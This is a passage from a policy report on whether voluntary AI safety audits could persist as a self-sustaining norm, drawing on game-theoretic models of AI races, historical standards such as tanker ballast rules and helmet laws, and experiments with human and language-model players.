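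One of Heal and Kunreuther's examples shows a more serious problem for temporary interventions. People are numbered from 1 to 10. Those who stay out get 0.91 times their own number, and those who join get one point for every other person who has joined. If person 10 joins, person 1 gains by joining too (1 against 0.91), then person 2 (2 against 1.82), and so on up to person 9. Heal and Kunreuther treat full adoption as an equilibrium here, but person 10 gets 9.1 by staying out and at most 9 by joining. A subsidy could get person 10 to join and so bring in all the others, but when it ended, person 10 would leave and the others would follow in reverse order. For adoption to last, the members of a tipping set therefore have to prefer the new norm themselves once everyone has adopted it.

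### Do the US leaders form a tipping set?

Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting where the six companies signed the White House accord but did not sign it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). No Chinese developer signed either. Even if the signatories are in the coordination game, they have to be able to keep auditing while these outsiders don't, and they are a tipping set only if the outsiders eventually start auditing too.

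With a threshold of two thirds, a signatory gains by continuing only if companies that never audit make up no more than a third of its competition. A signatory with 10 per cent of the market competes against the other 90 per cent, so the outsiders can have up to 30 per cent of the market. A signatory with 34 per cent competes against only 66 per cent, so the outsiders can have no more than 22 per cent. The biggest signatory would therefore be the first to gain by leaving, and its departure would do the most damage.

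The outsiders compete more for some customers than for others. Many Chinese developers release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. US hospitals may refuse to consider these models, so a developer that sells to hospitals would feel no pressure from them. A start-up looking for the cheapest capable model may consider mainly these. Audits could therefore last for models sold to hospitals and disappear for models sold to start-ups, and a company that sells to both might audit only some of its models.

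Microsoft and Amazon differ from the other outsiders because their cloud services sell other developers' models as well as their own. An audited model is still audited when a customer buys it through Amazon, so the two companies' absence from the accord matters mainly for the models they build themselves and any unaudited ones they host. If they required an audit for every model on their platforms, they might influence other developers more than some of the signatories do.

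The signatories are less likely to be able to tip the Chinese developers. Heal and Kunreuther's result about the most influential participants assumes that each one affects all the others equally, and they note that this rules out close ties between particular participants. Chinese developers, however, compete largely with one another. Suppose the US signatories make up 40 per cent of a Chinese developer's competition and other Chinese companies the remaining 60 per cent. Even if every signatory audits, the audited share is well below two thirds, so the developer skips audits if it expects its Chinese rivals to do the same. It would gain by auditing only if Chinese companies that make up another 27 per cent of its competition also audited.

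On these assumptions, the US leaders are not a tipping set for the world industry, however large they are. A tipping set would have to include at least one leading Chinese developer, but it could still be small. *Tipping Climate Negotiations* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2011) proposes looking for a tipping set of countries instead of negotiating a global agreement on greenhouse gas emissions. The equivalent for audits would be a deal among a few leading companies in the United States and China.

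Without such a deal, the signatories might still keep the norm going among themselves if the outsiders' share stayed small enough. With the permanent charge of 1 point, that share could be much larger. The charge lowers the threshold to one third, so each signatory would gain by continuing to audit even if outsiders made up as much as two thirds of its competition.

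## Which historical standards outlived the push that established them?

An experimental session lasts an hour or two, and a player who relapses loses only a little money. Governments and industries have pushed much harder on real practices, sometimes for decades, and a few of those pushes later ended. These cases involve companies, large sums and long periods, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because nobody chose at random which laws to repeal. The relevant facts in each case are what the push was, whether it ended, and whether someone who abandoned the practice alone would have gained.

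### Sweden changes sides

Swedes drove on the left until 1967, although Norwegians and Finns drove on the right. Most cars in Sweden already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits right-hand traffic. In a 1955 referendum, about 83 per cent voted against changing sides, but Parliament decided in 1963 to change anyway. After four years of preparation and a large publicity campaign, the authorities cleared most private traffic off the roads in the early hours of Sunday 3 September 1967. Drivers who were still out stopped shortly before five, crossed to the right, and set off again at five.

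For a while, speed limits were lower, and police, soldiers and volunteers helped at crossings. Accidents fell at first, probably because everyone was driving more carefully, and later returned to roughly their old level. The special measures ended, but drivers stayed on the right. The law still requires them to, but they would do so without it, as in Lewis's highway patrol example.

The 83 per cent had no way to act on their preference. Someone who would like the whole country to drive on the left still loses by being the only one who does. Going back would have taken another coordinated switch, with new road signs and bus doors on the other side again. (Samoa made the opposite change, from right to left, in 2009.)

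The common starting time also mattered. If all six developers in the auditing example began with the same round of releases, none would have to lose money by going first. But the Swedish case is weak evidence about whether audits would last, because a developer that skips one doesn't face an immediate danger like the head-on collision a driver risks on the wrong side of the road.

### Free certificates and browser warnings

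HTTPS encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, which stops others on the network from reading or altering the pages sent over it. To use it, a website needs a certificate, a digital file that browsers use to check the site's identity. Site owners used to pay for most certificates and install them by hand. In December 2015, a non-profit project called Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public, with software that could renew them automatically.

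Browser makers also began to penalise unencrypted sites. In January 2017 Google's Chrome browser started labelling unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they collected passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all unencrypted pages. According to Google, 30 to 45 per cent of the pages that Chrome users loaded in 2015 used HTTPS, depending on the operating system. By about 2020, the share was 95 to 99 per cent.

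The free certificates and browser warnings are both still in place, so HTTPS doesn't show what happens when a push stops. If the push stopped, most existing sites would probably keep HTTPS, because dropping it saves almost nothing once renewal is automatic, and browsers reserve some features for encrypted sites, including a faster way of loading pages. But the owner of a small new site might not bother to set it up if browsers gave no warning.

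The order of events is more useful for audits. In 2014 a browser that put a warning on most of the web would have annoyed its users and taught them to ignore it. By 2018 free certificates had made unencrypted pages rare enough for a warning to stand out. Similarly, a cloud company that refused to host unaudited AI models now might lose too many customers. If most developers were already auditing, it could refuse the rest without losing many.

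### Tankers that could not enter port

After unloading, an oil tanker used to wash out some cargo tanks and fill others with seawater to keep the ship stable. The water mixed with leftover oil, and the captain pumped the mixture into the sea before reaching the next port. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell 1995) puts the leftover oil at about 0.4 per cent of the cargo, or 400 tons on an average voyage. Tankers were discharging a million tons or more of oil each year.

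The treaty on pollution from ships, known as MARPOL, limits how much oil captains may discharge. Within 50 miles of the coast, a discharge must leave no visible trace of oil. Farther out, the limit is 60 litres per mile, and the total for a voyage may not exceed one 15,000th of the ship's cargo capacity. The treaty also requires certain equipment on large tankers. Those built before 1980 needed either *segregated ballast tanks*, which hold only seawater so that the ballast never touches the oil, or a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed the ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

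The discharge limits look like the better bargain. According to Mitchell, the separate tanks added $5 million to the cost of a ship and $1,500 to each voyage, and earned the owner nothing, while careful handling of the oily water could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Most shipping states objected to the tanks, and accepted them largely to avert a US proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. Yet Mitchell, in *Regime Design Matters*, found dramatically higher compliance with the equipment rule than with the discharge limits, although both applied to the same countries over the same period and both gave strong economic incentives to cheat. (The saving in oil was a weak motive for independent tanker owners, since the cargo usually belonged to someone else.)

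A captain can discharge oil far from land with little chance of being seen, but an inspector in any port can check whether a ship has a ballast tank. A government can also detain a ship that lacks the required equipment, which costs the owner money every day.

In *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures*, Barrett, Kaufman and Stiglitz (2024) report that ships meeting MARPOL's specifications now carry over 99 per cent of oil. They attribute this to member countries allowing only ships that meet the standards into their ports, and to the pressure on other countries to join, which grows as more do. The ozone treaty works similarly, by barring its members from trading the regulated chemicals with non-members.

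To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a tanker without the tanks would lose $20 million over its life if every port refused it, and proportionately less if only some did. If leaving the tanks out saves the owner $5 million, installing them becomes worthwhile once the ports that refuse such tankers handle a quarter of the ship's trade. As more owners install the tanks, other governments lose less trade by refusing tankers without them, because most of the tankers that call at their ports already comply.

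*Getting to Zero* (Barrett, 2022) models this idea mathematically for climate technologies. A new technology becomes cheaper for each country as others adopt it, and if the cost falls far enough, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game with a tipping point. Countries first decide whether to join a treaty. Members then decide together whether to switch, and outsiders decide individually after seeing the result. Members switch only if there are enough of them to reach the tipping point, so joining never commits a country to switching with too few others. In the model, every country joins and switches. MARPOL had a similar safeguard, since it could not take effect until at least 15 states with half of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. Its rules on oil came into force in October 1983.

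People don't always choose a self-sustaining agreement, even when they can. Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, let groups choose between a prisoner's dilemma, where the best possible result was attainable but not an equilibrium, and a tipping game, where the maximum might be lower but the equilibrium was better. Many groups kept choosing the prisoner's dilemma and did worse than those that eventually moved to the tipping game. The tanker rules pose much the same choice. Discharge limits could in principle stop almost all the pollution at less cost, but the tank requirement was the rule that owners obeyed.

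The port rules are still in force, so tankers are not an example of a norm that survived without enforcement. If every port stopped checking, an owner would save $5 million on each new ship by leaving out the tanks. The effect would take years to show because the tanks are built into the ship. If tankers last 25 years and owners replace them at a steady rate, 4 per cent of the fleet would change each year. After five years, 80 per cent of tankers would still have the tanks, so an observer might think the norm was sustaining itself.

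If only one government stopped inspecting ships, it would gain much less than a shipowner would if every government stopped. Ships calling at its ports would still need the required tanks to call elsewhere. The agreement among governments may therefore be close to self-sustaining, although owners comply only because of the inspections. The standard also did not stop the industry's technology from changing, since later rules required double hulls.

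A developer has to decide whether to allow an AI audit with every release, much as a ship's crew decides each time whether to discharge oil. Secure access for outside testers is more like a tank built into the ship, because it costs money once and then stays in place. But a developer can keep the access system and leave it unused.

### Motorcycle helmets without the law

No US state required motorcycle helmets before 1966. That year Congress passed a law under which states could lose part of their federal highway money if they did not require helmets for all riders. *Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal in Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) reports that 47 states had such laws by 1975, and that by 1978, after Congress had removed the penalty, half of the states had repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

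Congress tried a milder push in 1991. It offered grants to states with both helmet and seat belt laws, and made states without both move some of their highway money into safety programmes. This had little effect on helmet laws, and Congress dropped the penalty in 1995.

Two years later, Arkansas and Texas stopped requiring helmets for most adults. Arkansas had required them for all riders for more than twenty years. Texas had passed a law in 1968, relaxed it in 1977 and restored it in 1989. The last row of the table comes from *The effects of a mandatory motorcycle helmet law on helmet use*, which covers riders who died. The other rows come from Preusser and colleagues.

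| Share wearing helmets | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Riders on the road, Arkansas | 97% (1996) | 52% (May 1998) |
| Riders on the road, Texas | 97% (1997) | 66% (May 1998) |
| Injured riders, Arkansas | 53% (January–July 1997) | 29% (January–July 1998) |
| Injured riders, Texas | 91% (January–August 1997) | 57% (January–August 1998) |
| Riders killed, both states | 78% (1996) | 32% (2000) |

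The two Arkansas figures for the period before the change are hard to reconcile. If 97 per cent of riders wore helmets but only about 53 per cent of injured riders did, riders without helmets would have had to be nearly 30 times as likely to need an ambulance. Either the roadside survey overcounted helmets or the ambulance records undercounted them. The survey after the change also covered only 122 riders, in selected counties. But both measures fell by about 45 per cent, so helmet use clearly declined.

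Figures for riders killed understate helmet use, because helmets save some riders. Preusser and colleagues use a government estimate that helmets prevent 29 per cent of deaths in severe crashes. On that estimate, the last row corresponds to helmet use of about 83 and 40 per cent among all riders in such crashes. Three years after the repeal, there was no sign that helmet use had recovered.

Decades of near-universal helmet use seem to have done little to keep riders wearing helmets once the law no longer required it. A review by the US General Accounting Office found that use generally ranged from 42 to 59 per cent in states with no law or one that covered only some riders. Helmet use in Arkansas fell into that range within a year of the change, and use in Texas came close to it. Use had risen just as quickly in Texas in 1989, from less than 50 per cent just before the law to 90 per cent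 immediately after.

A motorcycle helmet protects just as well, and is just as hot and uncomfortable, whatever other riders wear, so motorcyclists did not face the coordination problem that ice hockey players did. After the repeal, riders who valued the protection kept wearing helmets, and those who had worn them only because of the law stopped. Riders may have felt some pressure to conform, but too little to keep helmet use high.

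After the repeal, helmet use fell even among injured riders under 21, whom both states still required to wear helmets. Preusser and colleagues do not establish why, but police can't easily tell a rider of 20 from one of 22, and young riders may have copied older ones. Exempting some AI developers from an audit rule could similarly reduce compliance among the rest if outsiders couldn't easily tell which models the rule covered.

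In Texas, motorcycle operator deaths rose from 101 in 1996 to 132 in 1998. In Arkansas they rose from 19 to 23, which is too small a change to mean much on its own.

State legislatures kept to the helmet standard better than riders did. About 20 states kept their helmet laws for all riders after Congress removed the penalty in 1975, and a few others later reinstated theirs. The temporary federal push therefore had a lasting effect in some states, but it did so through permanent state enforcement.

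### Stockholm's seven-month toll

From 3 January to 31 July 2006, Stockholm charged drivers up to 20 kronor each time they drove into or out of the inner city on a weekday. Traffic across the toll line fell by about a fifth. When the trial ended, most of the lost traffic returned at once. The transport economist Jonas Eliasson estimates in *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014) that traffic stayed 5 to 10 per cent below its level before the trial, and suggests that some drivers had formed new travel habits.

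On a congested road, cooperation makes cheating more attractive, because the trip gets faster for anyone who drives as more people stay at home or take the train. Once the charge was gone, the empty streets gave people a reason to drive. In the auditing coordination game, cooperation makes cheating less attractive.

The small reduction that remained does not fit this account very well. Some commuters may have tried the train because of the toll and found they preferred it. Others may simply not have reconsidered driving. The city also added bus services for the trial, and outside events affect traffic from year to year, so some of the difference may not be a lasting effect of the charge.

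The seven-month trial failed to change most people's driving, but it persuaded enough of them to accept a permanent charge. Although most residents had opposed the charge beforehand, a narrow majority of the city's voters supported it in a referendum in September 2006. The charge returned permanently in August 2007, and traffic fell again by about as much as before.

### Chemical plants and nuclear plants

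In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation worldwide. In 1988 the industry's main US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that had started in Canada, and required its members to take part.

All members therefore signed up, but for years the programme had neither outside audits nor serious penalties for companies that did little. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other US chemical companies. It found no evidence that the programme had made members improve faster, and some evidence that they were improving more slowly than non-members.

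Companies had different reasons for joining than for complying. An accident at one plant hurts the whole industry, so every company wants the others to be careful. But each pays the full cost of its own precautions and gets only a small part of the benefit to the industry's reputation. Membership worsens this prisoner's dilemma if it lets careless companies share the reputation of careful ones. Companies with poor records may also have had the most to gain from joining, so some of the gap that King and Lenox found may reflect which companies joined. From the mid-2000s the US association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

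In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran US nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies, inspect and rate each plant, and chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers'. Every US company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to INPO.

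*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), which proposes rewards for AI companies that invest in safety, uses the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to argue that a culture of safety can come before regulation. INPO did develop its own standards, often more demanding than the legal minimum, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already been licensing reactors since 1975 and could shut them down. The Commission later relied on INPO's accreditation of training programmes, so a company that lost its accreditation could expect trouble with the Commission as well.

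Insurers also backed INPO. The mutual company that insures US nuclear plants against property damage requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. If one reactor has an accident, federal law can require the owners of all the others to help pay for the damage, so each company has a direct financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

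Peer pressure had limits even with this support. In 1987 the Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Joseph Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. The shutdown gave INPO's criticism much more force, and the company's top executives soon left.

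The two industries also differed in ways unrelated to enforcement. Most nuclear operators in the 1980s were regional monopolies, so they could share safety information without helping a competitor. There were only a few dozen, and they ran similar equipment. Chemical companies were more numerous and more varied, and they competed for customers. AI developers are few, like the nuclear operators, but they compete fiercely. Copying INPO's inspections without a regulator and insurers to back them could therefore easily produce a program like the early Responsible Care.

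Arbel also argues that the effects of prestige tend to persist after an intervention ends, and cites a national quality award and a government programme that lets unusually safe workplaces fly a special flag. Workplaces in the flag programme have injury rates about half their industry's average. But safe workplaces are the most likely to apply and qualify, so the difference doesn't show how much the flag reduced injuries. It also doesn't show whether these workplaces would stay as safe if the government stopped awarding flags.

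### How many of these pushes really ended?

Only three of the seven pushes ended. In Sweden, the practice lasted after the special measures stopped, but in the other two cases, the helmet laws and the Stockholm toll, most or much of the effect disappeared. Browser makers, port inspectors and the nuclear regulator are still applying pressure. Responsible Care had little enforcement to withdraw. The historical record therefore contains many durable standards but little evidence that they would have lasted without continuing pressure.

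The cases people study are also a biased sample, because standards that fail early usually leave few records. Arbel describes one exception, Ford's attempt to sell safety in 1956. Ford offered seat belts for an extra $9, gained no competitive advantage, and scaled back the campaign. Volvo made three-point belts standard in 1959, nine years before US law required seat belts in new cars. Historians remember Ford's failure partly because seat belts later succeeded. There must be many other abandoned standards that nobody has had a reason to write about.

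Legislators are more likely to repeal a rule that many people resent, so the helmet laws may make relapse look more common than it would be if rules were repealed at random. Governments may also keep enforcing a rule that people would now follow anyway, in which case a self-sustaining norm would go unnoticed.

Hindsight is also a problem, because it is easy to look at a practice that lasted and decide that nobody could have gained by leaving it. The classification is more convincing when it rests on evidence other than the outcome, such as the $5 million cost of a tanker's ballast tanks or the low helmet use in Texas before its 1989 law. Classifying INPO and HTTPS involves more guesswork.

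Tankers are the clearest example of a standard that has lasted even though people would gain by abandoning it. Compliance is almost complete, but any owner would save money by building a ship without the required tanks if ports stopped checking. The table sorts the cases by what one party would gain from abandoning the standard alone if there were no push to maintain it.

| Practice | Would a lone deviator gain without the push? | Did the push end? | What happened |
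|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on the right in Sweden | No, it would risk a collision | Special measures ended; the law remains | The practice lasted |
| HTTPS | Existing sites, hardly; some new ones, slightly | No | Use rose to at least 95% |
| INPO's standards | Probably, by saving on safety | No | All US nuclear operators still belong |
| Ballast tanks on oil tankers | Yes, about $5 million per new ship | No | Compliant ships carry over 99% of oil |
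| Responsible Care | Yes, by saving on precautions | It had few penalties at first | Members improved no faster than others |
| Motorcycle helmets | Yes, for riders who dislike them | Yes, for most adults in 1997 | Use fell from 97% to 52% in Arkansas and 66% in Texas |
| Driving less in Stockholm | Yes, and more so as roads emptied | Yes, in July 2006, until the charge returned in 2007 | Most of the traffic came back |

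## Do AI developers face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma?

An AI developer's gain from dropping a safety practice that its rivals keep is much harder to estimate than a shipowner's savings from leaving out ballast tanks. Claims about whether developers face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma therefore rest on insiders' statements, mathematical models and a few small experiments.

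### What the insiders say

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signers write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Axios called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because any lab that slows alone risks losing to its competitors.

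But a company that slows down alone loses in the coordination game too. The two games differ in what a company would do if all its rivals were being careful, and neither the petition nor the Axios article addresses that. In a general slowdown, the last company would probably gain by racing on, since it could pull far ahead. It would gain much less by skipping an audit that delays one launch by a week.

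Some signers added comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which again fits both games. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and he would like the labs to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved. Like a declaration of intent, common knowledge can be enough to produce cooperation in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

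### Why cooperation might pay

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), the research paper behind the OpenAI summary discussed earlier, makes a more hopeful case. It treats responsible development as a collective action problem but loosens the usual definition. Under the older definition, which the philosopher Jon Elster derived from Schelling, each person does better by not cooperating "regardless of what others do". Askell and colleagues replace this with "given what we expect others will do". The older definition describes a prisoner's dilemma, while theirs also covers a coordination game in which everyone expects the others not to cooperate. In that game, better expectations would solve the problem.

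They also argue that the payoffs can change. Drug companies, too, gain by reaching the market early, but they generally don't race to the bottom on safety. They think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear more of the cost when a product fails. These pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

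The advantage of being first may also be smaller than it looks. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clear. Some economists argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Where that is true, a developer gains little by skipping safety work to save time.

Very fast progress would make cooperation harder. Companies that expect to compete over many products can respond to a rival's corner-cutting by cutting corners themselves, and that threat discourages corner-cutting in the first place. If progress were so fast that one system could decide the whole contest, rivals would have no later chance to respond. Askell and colleagues also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling. Calling their situation a prisoner's dilemma can be self-fulfilling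 too. If the six developers in the auditing example were really in the coordination game but all believed they were in a prisoner's dilemma, each would expect the others to skip their audits and would skip its own.

Rival companies have to talk to each other to build trust, which carries a legal risk. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of US antitrust law may deter companies from joint safety testing and sharing information, even when this would clearly be beneficial.

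### A race for one prize

The standard model of an AI race comes from Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. This makes the other teams less likely to win, which gives them a reason to cut their own precautions. Adding more teams can make a disaster more likely.

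*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into an evolutionary model. Safe developers work at a speed of 1 and unsafe ones at a higher speed, s. The first to finish wins a prize, and developers that tie share it. A developer that always cuts corners has a probability p of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has earned. A developer's payoff is its earnings per round, so one that works 1.5 times as fast earns the same prize at 1.5 times the rate.

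The table shows each developer's payoff in a two-developer race where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and the prize is much larger than any income earned during the race. Payoffs are scaled so that each developer gets 100 when both are safe.

| Risk of disaster | Both safe | Safe against unsafe | Unsafe against safe | Both unsafe | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 0 | 240 | 120 | Unsafe work is better for each and for both |
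| 50% | 100 | 0 | 150 | 75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 100 | 0 | 90 | 45 | Coordination game, unsafe risk-dominant |
| 90% | 100 | 0 | 30 | 15 | Coordination game, safe risk-dominant |

Han and colleagues divide the range of risks into three zones. Two safe developers earn 100 each, while two unsafe developers earn 100 × s(1 − p) each. Both developers are therefore worse off being unsafe than being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, or about 0.33. Below that boundary, in what the paper calls the innovation zone, developers earn more by being unsafe, even as a group.

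The upper boundary comes from risk dominance. A developer whose rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe earns 50 on average by being safe and 150 × s(1 − p) by being unsafe. Being safe earns more when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 0.78, and safety then spreads without regulation. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, both developers would be better off if both were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone and recommend regulation there.

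They do not ask whether that regulation could ever end, but the answer can be worked out from their payoffs. A developer that cuts corners alone earns 200 × s(1 − p), which is less than 100 if p is above 1 − 1/(2s), or about 0.67. Below that, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and a temporary rule would stop working once it was lifted. Between 0.67 and 0.78 they are in a coordination game, where "both safe" could outlast the rule, although random mistakes would tend to undo it. At a risk of 0.75, the payoffs divided by 25 are 4, 0, 3 and 1.5, compared with 4, 0, 3 and 2 in the coordination game at the start of this report.

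More competitors make the problem worse, because a single developer that cuts corners on safety can take the prize from all the others. With six developers, "all safe" is an equilibrium only if the risk is above 89 per cent, and safety spreads without intervention only if the risk is above about 95 per cent.

No company is likely to believe that skipping one audit carries an 89 per cent chance of ruin, so taken literally the model puts the six developers in a prisoner's dilemma. But in the model, even the smallest lead wins everything. If cutting corners made a developer only 5 per cent faster, "both safe" in a race between two would still require a risk of at least 52 per cent. Real customers don't all choose whichever company launches a week earlier, so the model probably overstates the risk needed for developers to keep to a practice that causes only a short delay.

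The innovation zone also deserves some suspicion because it depends on the model counting earnings per round. If developers cared only about the size of the prize and not when they received it, two safe developers would always do better than two unsafe ones. The model also defines welfare as the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to the public. Han and colleagues tested a version in which a disaster also hurts the safe competitor, but the boundaries stayed the same because a safe developer racing an unsafe one has already lost the prize.

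In a very long race, ordinary sales matter more than the prize, and developers can respond to one another. The model includes a conditional strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move. This helps little in a short race, where an unsafe rival still wins the prize, but in a long race the rival has an advantage for only one round. With the paper's standard values and no chance that outsiders detect unsafe work, the conditional strategy is risk-dominant against constant corner-cutting once the risk is above 25 per cent. Detection also matters more in a long race, because a developer that is caught loses that round's sales, which in a short race are trivial next to the prize.

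### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the race. Before the race starts, two developers can agree to develop AI safely. Either may refuse, and nobody punishes a developer that refuses and then cuts corners. If a developer pledges and then cuts corners, its rival or an outside institution may impose a penalty that slows its work.

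Penalizing all unsafe work reduced risk-taking even in the innovation zone. Penalizing only broken pledges made developers safer in the dilemma zone without reducing risk-taking in the innovation zone. At moderate risk in the dilemma zone, the developers that did best pledged to be safe, were safe with others who pledged, cut corners against those who refused, and punished those who broke their pledges. A rival therefore gained nothing by refusing to pledge, because it never got to race against a safe developer.

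The same approach works in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. If either developer refuses to pledge, both skip their audits and get 2 points each. If both make the pledge and keep it, they get 4 each. A developer that breaks the pledge gets 5 minus the penalty, so any penalty above 1 point makes keeping it the better choice. However, some developers in the model made false pledges when punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat.

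The penalties in this model never end, so it supports permanent enforcement of a promise that companies were free not to make. That demands less than permanent regulation of everyone, but it is still not a self-sustaining norm. The model also has only two developers in each race. If there were six, and auditing would stop if any of them refused to sign, one reluctant company could bring down the agreement.

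### Agreements that need only some of the members

*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) models ethics agreements without penalties. Each member of a group either gives up something to follow the agreement or ignores it. Unless enough members follow it, there is some probability that everyone loses part of what they have. The simulations have members imitate one another and occasionally choose at random, to find which outcome lasts longest.

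The same model can produce several games. When following the agreement requires a large sacrifice relative to the expected loss, the result is a prisoner's dilemma and almost nobody follows it. When the sacrifice is smaller, there are two stable states, one in which nobody follows the agreement and one in which followers and free-riders coexist. Which state lasts longer depends on the size of the sacrifice, the perceived danger, the group's size and the number of followers needed. It is rare for everyone to end up following the agreement.

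The free-riders survive because a member's effort changes the outcome only if the group would otherwise be exactly one follower short. If members choose independently and all have the same probability of following the agreement, one member's choice is decisive at most 35 per cent of the time in a group of six that needs three followers, and at most 18 per cent of the time in a group of twenty that needs ten. This is why LaCroix and Mohseni recommend small groups. In the auditing example, by contrast, a larger industry made the norm sturdier.

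They also advise keeping costs low, letting members choose whether to join, and not combining many demands in one agreement, since a company that would accept most of them might reject the whole package. A six-company accord limited to audits would fit this advice better than UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which they discuss and which had to satisfy 193 member states. But they assume that everyone who agrees to cooperate does so, and companies in a voluntary accord might not.

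### People and language models in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (July 2026) reported how people behave in a race like this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5. An unsafe choice also had a higher immediate payoff than a safe one, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe rival. A race lasted at least five rounds and about nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end.

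Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback depended on how often the winner had been unsafe, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent in the three versions of the experiment.

The researchers had predicted, in a plan they registered beforehand, that people would be safer when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60. They found no difference. People's general willingness to take risks, which the researchers measured separately, did not predict their choices either. (The researchers added the 10 per cent version later.)

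The rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race against someone who is always safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize. Even in the riskiest version, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so a player who makes it averages about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. In all three versions, players therefore have a strong incentive to make an occasional unsafe choice, unless their rival responds by doing the same.

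The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. When the race was level and a player had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were 80 to 90 per cent higher if the rival had just been unsafe. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After both players had been safe, those who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first choice. When a player had just been unsafe and the rival safe, the estimate was in the opposite direction, with players who were behind less likely to choose unsafely. The researchers ran all these exploratory analyses after their main predictions failed, and they caution against interpreting the results as cause and effect.

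The response to the rival's last move is still worth taking seriously, because coordination in Brandts and Cooper's groups also often broke down after one person cut their hours.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same race with seven language models in August. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rate of unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The human rate was 56 per cent. GPT-5.4-nano's average was close, at 54 per cent, but its behaviour still differed from that of humans. When the researchers sorted the games into eleven common patterns, humans showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

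The researchers also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Stronger models would probably do better, but a simulation with language models could still give almost any answer about the industry, depending on which model played the companies.

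### Rules that backfire and rules that companies want

If the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, a government might have to regulate them permanently, but a badly placed rule can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue from the final product.

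To illustrate their equations with invented numbers, suppose each unit of safety adds 4 points of revenue, the companies split the revenue equally, and contributing x units of safety costs a company x² points.

| Rule | Developer adds | Adapting company adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapting company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Final product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
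| Developer must add 2 and final product must reach 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

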